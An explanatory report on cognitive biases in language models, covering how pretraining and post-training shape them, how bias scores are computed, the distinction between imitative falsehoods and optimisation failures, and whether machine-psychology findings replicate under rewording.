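# Telling imitation of human biases from optimisation failures in language models

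## How language models are trained and how their biases are measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. When researchers give these models the questions that psychologists use to study human judgement, the answers often change with details that should not matter, such as the wording of an option or an irrelevant number. In people, psychologists call a systematic shift of this kind a cognitive bias. A language model may show one because it copied the pattern from human text, because a later stage of training created or enlarged it, or because something in the prompt (the text the model is responding to) brings it about. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how developers train the models and how researchers measure bias.

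Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, put clinical questions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and had it answer in the role of 500 different clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that 75% of the answers recommended a lung cancer operation when the question gave its survival statistics, but only 12% did when the question gave its death statistics. Earlier studies had found a gap of 34 percentage points among human physicians, so GPT-4's gap of 63 points was in the same direction and nearly twice as large. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model of about the same age, showed no such gap.

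This kind of rewording still changes newer models' answers, though it seldom reverses them. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, and stated each probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain", and flipped it between yes and no in only 0.63%.

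### The stages of training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, developers take a very large collection of text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training procedure adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70% of writers continue a certain passage with a mistake, a model that minimises the penalty gives that mistake a probability of 70%, because the penalty doesn't take into account whether a continuation is sensible. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency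 to answer questions helpfully.

All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect example requests with suitable responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token, as in pretraining. The model learns to produce responses like the examples, so its behaviour depends heavily on who wrote them and what they contain. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes two widely used datasets. Flan gathers over 1,000 language-processing tasks in a single-question format, while Tulu-2 consists of longer conversations between a user and an assistant.

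In preference training, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods reinforce whatever the raters tend to prefer, which includes accuracy where raters can recognise it and may include a confident tone or a cautious recommendation where they cannot.

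Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, usually writing out a long chain of reasoning first, and a program compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A question like the one about the lung operation has no answer key, so any effect on such questions has to carry over from mathematics and code. Companies differ in how they order, mix and repeat these stages.

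A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its behaviour can still vary considerably between prompts because it computes the probability of each new token from all the text before it. Including a job description or a worked example can change the answer, but only while that text is in the prompt. Using conversational prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that three models changed their recommendation between gain and loss wording in 34.2% of comparisons. The figure fell to 6.7% for the same models when the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

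### Six standard biases and the norms behind them

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement or choice that results from something which, by a stated norm, should not matter. The norm is part of the definition, because without one there is only a shift. Researchers mostly appeal to logic, to probability theory, to expected utility (weigh the value of each outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest total), or to invariance, the requirement that an irrelevant change of wording should leave the answer alone. Six biases come up repeatedly in work on language models:

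- Anchoring: an uninformative number pulls a later estimate toward itself.
- The framing effect: a choice changes when the same outcomes appear as gains in one description and as losses in another.
- Loss aversion: a loss weighs more heavily than a gain of the same size, so that many people refuse a coin toss that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails.
- The certainty effect: a guaranteed outcome gets extra weight compared with one that is merely probable.
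- The decoy effect: adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the first two draws choices toward the option that beats it.
- Belief bias: people accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, or reject a valid one because its conclusion is not.

Some of these biases violate their norm more clearly than others. Belief bias is an error of logic, since an argument's validity does not depend on whether its conclusion is true. The certainty effect conflicts with expected utility. Suppose someone takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but also takes a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. If u is the value of an amount and u(0) = 0, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000), which contradicts the second choice, so no assignment of values makes both choices the best available.

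Loss aversion is harder to classify as a mistake. A cautious person can refuse a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100 and still maximise expected utility, if losing the $100 would matter more to them than winning the $110. Refusing is a mistake only by the stricter norm of maximising expected payoff in dollars. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compare the risky choices of 20 models with that stricter norm and with the choices of 360 people. The people's choices correlated with the payoff-maximising ideal at only 0.14. Ge and colleagues attribute this to their selection of gambles, which brought out the ways people depart from that ideal.

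### The bias score

To measure a bias, researchers write two versions of each question, a neutral control and a treatment that adds an element that should not matter. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 30 biases. Its anchoring example casts the model as a marketing manager who must set a budget for promoting a new service, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The control contains only the question of which level the manager chooses. In the treatment, that question comes after another, whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

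The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to the length of the answer scale. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, defines it as

s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the mean option numbers the model chose in the treatment and control versions, and n is the number of options. The largest possible move is n − 1 steps, so the score lies between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 if the human bias would push the answer up the scale and −1 if it would push it down. In the budget question, a high anchor should raise the answer, so k is +1. With a control mean of 5 and a treatment mean of 7, the score is (7 − 5)/10 = +0.2, a move of two steps out of a possible ten. If the anchor were low, k would be −1, and a fall from 5 to 3 would also score +0.2. For a choice between two options, the formula reduces to a difference in shares, which is +0.63 for GPT-4's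 answers about the lung operation.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by the larger answer instead of by n − 1. Under their formula, a move from 5 to 7 scores 2/7, or about 0.29, while a move of the same size from 1 to 3 scores 2/3, or about 0.67.

A positive score means that the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers do, and a negative score means that it shifted in the opposite direction. A negative score is not a sign of better reasoning, because the answer still depends on something irrelevant. Kraishan gave 30 vignettes from the Malberg benchmark to seven models from four developers and found a mean score of +0.163 for anchoring but −0.336 for framing. Malberg and colleagues had found a mean framing score of +0.41 in 20 earlier models. Kraishan tested newer models, used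 only five vignettes per bias, and sampled ten answers to each question instead of one, and the data do not show which of these differences matters. The reversal in framing may be due in large part to the five vignettes, since Zhang and colleagues found that newer models treated options worded as losses as riskier, much as people tend to.

A score of zero is the hardest to interpret. It may mean that the model ignored the anchor or the frame, but a program that picks options at random also averages about zero. The random baseline of Malberg and colleagues did so even though its individual answers varied more than those of any model they tested. Its mean absolute score was 0.54, against 0.41 for the most erratic model. The smallest model in that study, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters (weights), seemed to show little bias, scoring 0.10 for framing and 0.15 for anchoring. But it also failed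 to choose any option in 33% of the tests, so its low scores may mean that it often didn't follow the question well enough to be misled by it.

Averages can also hide a bias when half the scenarios score +0.4 and the other half −0.4, because the scores cancel out. Kraishan therefore reports the absolute size |s| alongside the signed score. But chance differences between two small samples push |s| above zero even for a model with no bias. Repeating the same prompt gives a sense of how large those chance differences are. In the experiment with conversational prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers to identical wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to gain and loss wording disagreed 34.3% of the time, a gap too large to be mostly noise.

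The score also does not measure human-likeness, which is how closely a model's responses match those of people. Measuring that requires human answers to the same questions. GPT-4 was more biased than the physicians about the lung operation, so its responses matched theirs poorly.

### Whether less bias means better decisions

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives two reasons against concluding that biases should be removed because they are defined as departures from optimal reasoning. *Clarifying the muddle*, a taxonomy of cognitive biases in medicine, notes that this conclusion is easy to draw and that many clinical guidelines reflect it.

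One view is that many biases come from mental shortcuts that serve people well in most situations. The field's founders, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, held a similar view. Zukier (2017) recounts in *Flipping Patients and Frames* that they regarded such shortcuts as often useful but also as a source of systematic errors. Dentella and colleagues apply this point to framing. A physician may speak of survival or of death depending on the alternatives medicine can offer, and this choice gives the patient something to hold on to while deciding.

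Their other reason is that removing a bias means choosing a norm to replace it, and that choice is not neutral. They imagine a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. If the car has a bias toward inaction, it drives on. Removing that bias makes it turn, which also reflects a moral view.

Responding to framing can be reasonable in ordinary conversation. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive often means to encourage, and a listener who takes the hint is reasoning well. In an experiment, the researcher's wording carries no such hint, but the model has no way to detect this. A framing score can therefore mix a fair inference about the speaker with sensitivity to wording alone. The two descriptions may also differ slightly in content. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand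 (2026) offered models a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios, one of them an outbreak threatening 600 people. All six models chose the sure option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. However, Chandramouli and Gernand caution that "200 people are saved" omits the fate of the other 400, which "400 people will die" states.

They also decline to call either option correct. In the outbreak scenario, the sure option and the gamble both save 200 people on average, and a decision maker may reasonably pick either. Any fault lies in the two answers taken together. Despite the objection, such answers can still be called irrational in the sense of inconsistent, which requires only the norm of invariance. Recommending the lung operation 75% of the time under one description and 12% under the other is wrong whether or not the operation is the right treatment. If the descriptions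 carry the same information and one course is better for these patients, at least one of those rates is too high or too low. Calling loss aversion irrational is a much stronger claim, because a cautious chooser can be perfectly consistent. Anyone who makes that claim has to name the norm being violated and defend it.

Consistency is also a weak standard. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's advice can be stable but bad, and a model that answered "no" to every question would score exactly zero on every test of this kind.

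## What counts as imitation and what counts as an optimisation failure

A bias score does not show why a model's answer moved. The most useful distinction for explaining this comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which separated two reasons why language models state falsehoods. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The correct answer is 152,643. GPT-3 got it wrong because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. The largest version of GPT-3 also wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. It made this error because it had learned its training text well, and people often write that about mirrors.

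Lin and colleagues call the answer about the mirror an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is highly likely in the model's training text. The training objective rewards this answer and penalises the wrong product. A model can therefore fail its user because it predicts text well or because it predicts it badly. Better prediction would correct the multiplication but make the superstition more likely. Imitation also causes errors outside factual questions. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained on public code learned to write bugs because public code contains many.

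### Falsehoods that the training objective rewards

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Lin and colleagues believe that a substantial portion of the false answers were imitative, based on four patterns in the results.

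Larger models did worse, as one would expect if they learn common misconceptions more faithfully. GPT-3's share of true answers fell from 37% at 350 million parameters to 20% at 175 billion. Much of this fall occurred because the benchmark counts "no comment" and irrelevant truths as true, and small models gave more answers of that sort. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%. A multiple-choice version of the test is better evidence because models can't avoid the question, and larger models did worse on that version too.

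Lin and colleagues' selection of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They tested draft questions on that model and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. On these, the largest model still had a lower average truth score than the smallest (0.28 against 0.38), although its score was no longer the lowest of the four sizes.

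Results from similar models also point to imitation. GPT-Neo/J is an open family of models that resembles GPT-3 but was trained on different text. Although nobody had selected the questions to make these models fail, the share of true answers fell from 44% in the smallest version to 27% in the largest. Misconceptions that are common on the web should carry over in this way. An oddity in how GPT-3 reacts to certain phrasings is less likely to carry over, though Lin and colleagues grant that it could.

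They also ran two checks on wording. First, they turned benchmark questions into ordinary trivia of the same form by changing one to three words. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these matched controls, so the form of the questions had not misled them. Second, they paraphrased the original questions. This hardly changed the scores, and the largest models remained less truthful than the smaller ones.

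Lin and colleagues concede that a weakness in handling meaning is harder to rule out than one in handling wording. One of their questions asks what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. A model that accepts any premise in a question would fail this one however it was paraphrased. It would still pass the matched controls, because ordinary trivia questions contain no false premises. Studies of bias face the same difficulty, since a good control can show that the anchor changed the answer without showing that the model copied people who were anchored.

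Some later models became more truthful again at the largest sizes. Anthropic had trained one of them to behave as if it had been given a prompt encouraging honesty. Without that extra training, the model showed the same decline as GPT-3. This fits the imitation account, since the decline disappeared once the model had an objective besides prediction.

### From false answers to biased ones

A false answer is a single statement, but a bias is a difference between two answers, so the definition needs some adjusting. Imagine a model that predicts its training text perfectly, and let s* be its bias score on some test. Let s_base be the score of the actual base model and s_tuned the score after post-training. Then

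s_tuned = s* + (s_base − s*) + (s_tuned − s_base)

The equation is true by algebra, and each term corresponds to a different cause. The first, s*, is the bias in the text and counts as imitation. The second is the base model's error as a predictor. The third is whatever post-training added or removed. The terms can have opposite signs, so a model may score near zero because post-training cancelled a bias it had imitated.

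Nobody can measure s* directly, because no collection of text contains thousands of human continuations of the same test question. Researchers use human participants' answers as a substitute. If the physicians' answers to the lung cancer question were a fair substitute, imitation would account for 0.34 of GPT-4's score of 0.63, and something else would account for the remaining 0.29. But text about lung surgery also comes from patients, textbooks and papers about framing, so the true value of s* could be well above or below 0.34.

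An exaggerated bias can also result from how researchers collect the answers. Suppose that 55% of writers choose the operation after reading survival statistics and 45% after reading death statistics. If a model matches these frequencies and researchers sample its answers in proportion to their probabilities, it scores +0.10. Many researchers instead take the most likely answer every time, a setting called temperature zero, which Lin and colleagues used. The same model then always recommends the operation after survival statistics and never after death statistics, so it scores +1. A bias much larger than the human one is therefore weak evidence against imitation unless the researchers sampled the answers or read the probabilities directly.

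### Prediction errors that copy nobody

The term s_base − s* can be large and can look quite unlike human error. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with one right answer and a mechanical rule for finding it. They expected models trained by autoregression (predicting each word from the words before it) to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even though likelihood has no bearing on whether it is right.

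Their main example is a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it amounts to finding the message with the highest probability given the coded text. By Bayes' rule, that is the message that maximises

P(coded text | message) × P(message)

For a cipher, the first factor is zero for every message except the right one, so the second should make no difference. But a model's estimates are never that exact. Suppose it puts the first factor at 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.1 for a similar one, but the similar sentence is 20 times more common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so the model gives the wrong sentence.

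The results matched this reasoning. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. It once changed "their names were chanted" to "their names were changed". The size of the shift also mattered, even though a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13 for anyone who knows the rule. Web text contains many examples of shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, and GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used those shifts, but under 3% for every other shift. Given a message with a shift of 10, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

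The Hamlet answer shows why imitation needs a precise definition. GPT-4 copied the words from human text, but people do not generally make the mistake of decoding ciphers into Shakespeare. A better test than whether an error's content comes from human writing is whether a perfect predictor of the training text would still make the error. Such a predictor would repeat the superstition about mirrors but decode the message correctly. By this test, the cipher errors are optimisation failures, specifically incomplete learning, even though the frequencies of human text determine which wrong answer appears.

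Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can leave such errors in place, even though it rewards correct answers instead of likely ones. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. It was nearly perfect at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task on which earlier models had done much worse than on ordinary acronyms. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It seemed to do as well at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order as into alphabetical order, but when every word in the list began with the letter i, it did better at alphabetical order, the more common task. Developers have since released far stronger models, so these results don't show whether the errors persist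 today.

McCoy and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so they expect, but have not shown, that people would be less affected. An earlier version of the work, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), suggests that people decoding a sentence about "a bridge of their owl" would probably write "own", as the models tended to. McCoy and colleagues also note that other training objectives could produce the same effects, since any system that models text will be sensitive to how common the text is.

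The same version explains that tests from psychology can make models look more human than they are, because they probe for mistakes that people make and miss mistakes that only a model makes. For example, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when the problem used digits, but 17% when it spelled the numbers out in alternating capitals, a condition that no standard test of human judgement would include.

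A bias in a base model is not necessarily imitation. Suppose a base model gives a higher budget estimate after a question that mentions 87%. It may have learned this from people whose estimates were anchored. It may also have learned that nearby numbers in a document, such as an asking price and an offer, tend to be similar, and applied that pattern where the first number is irrelevant. Both tendencies come from pretraining, but only the first copies a human bias.

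### Hard cases

Human text can display a bias or describe one. A transcript of a negotiation may display anchoring, with the buyer's offers staying close to the seller's opening price. A psychology textbook describes anchoring when it reports that people who saw a high number gave high estimates. A model that continues an account of a famous experiment may recall the published result as it would the date of a battle. This is imitation under the definition, since the bias is present in the text, but it is not evidence that the model's other judgements are anchored. An unfamiliar scenario with the same structure helps to distinguish recall from anchored judgement, because a memorised result should not carry over to it. Textbooks also call anchoring a mistake, so a model that recognises the experiment may avoid the bias there and show it elsewhere.

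The prompt affects which part of its training text a model imitates. With the same weights, GPT-3 gave true answers to 20% of the TruthfulQA questions with the standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness and 13% with one that discouraged it. Most of the improvement over the standard prompt came from noncommittal answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%. A claim that a model imitates "human text" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which text the prompt resembles.

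Suppose raters overvalue certainty and keep picking the response that recommends a guaranteed option. Preference training then teaches the model this human bias, even if none of the text it learned to predict contains it. Under this report's definitions, the bias is an optimisation failure because it comes from the reward. It doesn't clearly fit Lin and colleagues' distinction, because the model has succeeded at a faulty objective. The classification matters in practice because choosing different raters might help, whereas removing biased text from pretraining would not.

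Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict text. If the people who wrote the example responses overvalued certainty and the model learned this bias from them, the bias is imitation, even though it first appears after pretraining. A bias that is missing from the base model but present in the tuned one can therefore come from either imitation or an optimisation failure.

**An anchor that is evidence**

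In the best-known anchoring experiment, Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage, and people who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) discusses two ways such behaviour could be reasonable.

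One is that the number may be a clue. Outside a laboratory, someone who asks whether a quantity is above 60 usually has a reason for mentioning 60. Suppose that a listener's own best guess is m, with variance v, and that the listener treats the number a as a measurement with error variance w. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

m + (a − m) × v/(v + w)

With m = 30, a = 60, v = 100 and w = 300, the estimate is 37.5. A less knowledgeable listener, with v = 300, should say 45. If the listener knows that the number is random, w is infinite and the number should have no effect. The participants could see that a wheel had produced the number, but it still affected their estimates, so treating the number as evidence cannot fully explain human anchoring.

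The other possibility, which Lieder and colleagues develop into a mathematical model, is that thinking takes time. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change, which they are more likely to accept if it leads to a more plausible value. After enough steps, the estimate no longer depends on the starting point. Each step has a cost, though, so the best number of steps n is the one that minimises

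expected error after n steps + γn

where γ is the cost of one step relative to the cost of error. For realistic costs this number is small, and the person sensibly stops while the estimate is still close to the anchor. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, had already found that a process of this kind gives reasonably accurate answers long before it becomes independent of where it started.

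In two companion experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed that people adjust less when time is costly and more when errors are costly. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, however, reports that grogginess after waking at night did not strengthen anchoring, although one would expect tired people to adjust less. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* offers another explanation of the bias, that people give too much weight to existing beliefs, whereas a person who follows a clue gives weight to new information. Because the human mechanism is in dispute, a model that matches human anchoring data could be matching any of several processes.

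These accounts affect how to classify a language model's anchoring. If the model is uncertain about a quantity and the prompt doesn't say where a number came from, shifting its estimate toward that number can be a sound inference. When it is, the model violates no norm, so there is no bias for imitation or optimisation failure to explain. If the prompt says the number is random, the same shift is a bias, and it could come from copying people or from overapplying a rule that usually works. Anchoring tests should therefore vary both what the model knows and how informative the number is.

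The argument that thinking takes time applies less easily to language models. Next-token training does not penalise a model for taking longer, and a standard model uses a fixed sequence of computations for each token, however hard the question is. The nearest equivalent to a person thinking for longer is a written chain of reasoning, in which a model could start at the anchor and adjust in steps. If it worked that way, longer reasoning should reduce the bias.

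### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect if a bias has a single cause. It divides optimisation failure into incomplete learning and a faulty reward, because they lead to different expectations. Every bias score measures a response to a prompt, so "in-context effect" here means that another feature of the prompt, such as the order of the options or an accompanying example, produces the apparent bias. Cross-tuning means training each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets. A persona is the character or speaker whose responses the model produces.

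| Test | Imitation | Incomplete learning | Faulty reward | In-context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a psychology experiment | Same direction as in people; the same conditions strengthen it | Any direction, including errors people do not make | Follows what raters prefer | Varies with layout |
| Compare base and tuned models | In the base model, unless example responses introduced it | In the base model | Weak or absent in the base model | In both, if the prompt is the same |
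| Cross-tuning | Follows the base model, or the dataset if its responses show the bias | Mostly follows the base model | No prediction, as the reward is not varied | Little change |
| Reword or reformat the prompt | Survives | Worse with rare wording | Survives | Disappears with the feature responsible |
| Change the persona | Varies as it does between groups of people | Little systematic change | Strongest in the assistant's usual role | Depends on what the description adds |
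| Use larger base models | Approaches the level in the text | Shrinks | No prediction, as base models have no reward training | No fixed direction |
| Intervene inside the network | Changes with components that represent the speaker | Shrinks when components that do the task work better | Shrinks when preference training's changes are undone | Shrinks when the feature's influence is blocked |

These are tendencies, and a real bias may have several causes at once. Some entries also depend on further assumptions. For instance, a larger model may imitate more accurately and still show less bias if it is better at recognising that the prompt calls for a careful expert. The expectations about the network's internals are the least secure, because they assume that researchers can identify what a component does. Blocking the anchor's influence would remove anchoring whatever the cause, so it would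 not help distinguish imitation from an optimisation failure.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can point to a faulty reward, but it cannot separate imitation from incomplete learning, since both would produce a bias in the base model. Larger base models are more useful for telling those two apart. The most direct test would be to remove text that displays the bias and repeat the pretraining, which should eliminate an imitated bias but not one with another cause. This test is expensive and requires a way to find the relevant text.

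How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that imitation and incomplete learning seem equally likely at first, so the odds are 1 to 1. Researchers then find that a model's estimates move toward an anchor, as people's do. If this result has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 even though the result was likely under imitation.

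Suppose researchers test base models of increasing size and find that the bias steadily shrinks. If this result has a probability of 0.2 under imitation and 0.6 under incomplete learning, the likelihood ratio is 1/3, and the probability of imitation falls from 50% to 25%. One such result is more informative than any number of results that are equally likely under both explanations, because those leave the odds at 1 to 1.

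## Whether findings from machine psychology replicate

All of these tests assume a stable bias to explain. If a bias disappears when someone rewords the question, there is no point in looking for its cause. Most reports of such biases come from machine psychology, a field named by Hagendorff and colleagues, in which researchers give language models psychological experiments and questionnaires designed for people.

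*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) separates two aims researchers have in repeating human experiments on models. Some want the model to stand in for human participants, so they judge it by how closely its answers match people's. Others want to learn about the model itself, so a mismatch can be as informative as a match. Researchers who ask whether a bias is imitation have the second aim, but much of the evidence comes from researchers with the first.

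An unreliable measure limits what researchers can learn about causes. The reliability of a test, r, is the correlation between two sets of scores that should be equivalent. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, points out that the test's correlation with anything else can't exceed √r. Suppose researchers score 20 models for anchoring with two equivalent sets of questions, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.40. Even if the amount of preference training alone determined how strongly each model anchored, either set of scores would be expected to correlate with that amount at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63. If the two sets of scores didn't correlate at all, researchers couldn't use either to identify a cause.

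Repeating an identical prompt is not enough to establish reliability. At temperature zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, but that answer may still change when the options are relabelled. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes much early work in machine psychology as haphazard and not reproducible outside its exact settings, which researchers often documented poorly.

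### Classic problems on GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the model twelve short problems from well-known experiments. One describes a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and politically active, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People commonly choose it anyway, and GPT-3 did too.

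GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly. Binz and Schulz classed all twelve answers as human-like, but they counted any answer that was either correct or a common human mistake. Where a problem had only those two options, they added a third that was neither, so a program choosing at random would have given a human-like answer to it two times in three.

Binz and Schulz did not think that GPT-3 could pass as a human participant, partly because small changes to a problem could make it answer wrongly. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 gave the right answer, A and 7, which most people miss. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

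In another problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The common mistake is to say that the ball costs $0.10. When Binz and Schulz changed the comparison to the nonsensical "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", GPT-3 still answered $0.10, probably because it recognised a familiar text.

They therefore also gave GPT-3 over 13,000 choices between gambles, which a program wrote out from a large data set. The largest version of GPT-3 chose better than chance but worse than people. When they repeated an analysis by Kahneman and Tversky on the probabilities GPT-3 gave to each option, they found three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in people, whereas a faithful copy of human choices should have shown all six. The three were the framing effect, the certainty effect, and a tendency to give more weight to the difference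 between chances of 1% and 2% than between 41% and 42%.

Later models do much better on the card problem, though not in every language. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT solved a modified version 85% of the time in English, compared with 19% of people, and 45% of the time in Russian, compared with 49% of people. A researcher who tested only in Russian might have concluded that ChatGPT reasoned about as badly as people.

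### Replications on a large scale

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the human participants. Each model reproduced between 73 and 81% of the main effects (the effects of a single factor, such as the wording of an option) and between 46 and 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

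These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often the models show an effect where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that the models showed a significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies did not. A significant result from such a model is therefore weak evidence that people show the effect.

The direction of the effect is more informative. If a replication has to match the human direction, a model that produces significant effects 80% of the time but in random directions would replicate 40% of human effects. Cui and colleagues found far higher rates, from 73 to 81%. For interactions, however, their range starts at 46%, only six points above what the random model would achieve.

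The models also exaggerated the size of the effects. This can happen even when a model's average answers move exactly as far as people's, because psychologists usually divide the difference between two averages by the spread of individual answers:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other)/standard deviation

A 0.4-point difference between two groups of people gives d = 0.2 if their answers have a standard deviation of 2. The same difference in a model's answers gives d = 0.8 if their standard deviation is only 0.5. Less varied answers also make a small difference more likely to be statistically significant, so some of the surprising effects may be real but too small for the human studies to detect. They may also be accidents of wording. Lin warns that treating a thousand answers from one model as a thousand independent participants makes the results look far more certain than they are.

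In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2 on GPT-3.5. Many Labs 2 was a project in which laboratories in many countries repeated well-known psychology experiments. In six of the studies, GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time, so the researchers could not carry out their planned analysis. It reproduced the results of three of the other eight. In one survey, it identified as a political conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as a liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

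Cui and colleagues' higher rates may be due to their newer models, their choice of experiments, or both. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a third large replication, which used over 19,000 personas run on Claude 3.5 to test 133 effects from 45 studies of media and communication. Interactions again replicated poorly, with only 27% reproduced.

Malberg and colleagues' benchmark covers more biases, with 30,000 tests set in 200 decision-making scenarios. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models. Because the scenarios were new, the models are unlikely to have recalled published answers. However, the benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models' biases are as large as those of humans.

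### Changes of wording

The results of a sound measure should depend on a question's meaning, not its form. Models have changed their answers when only the form changed, and kept the same answers when the meaning changed.

Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. The questions in each pair differed either in a way known to affect people's answers, such as the order of the options, or in a way that people ignore, such as typing errors. According to a summary by Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the models generally did not show the human pattern, and RLHF made them less sensitive to the changes that affect people but more sensitive to those that don't. This counts against the idea that the models had simply copied the way people answer surveys.

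*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier study that had found human-like moral preferences. In that study's scenarios, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose between two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg relabelled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2 7B's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

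A model that ignores the content of the scenarios should show no preferences. Llama 2 seemed to have some because the earlier study had distributed the outcomes unevenly between Case 1 and Case 2. For example, the option favouring the larger group was Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2, so a tendency to answer "Case 1" looked like a preference for saving more lives. The same tendency also looked like a preference for pets over humans.

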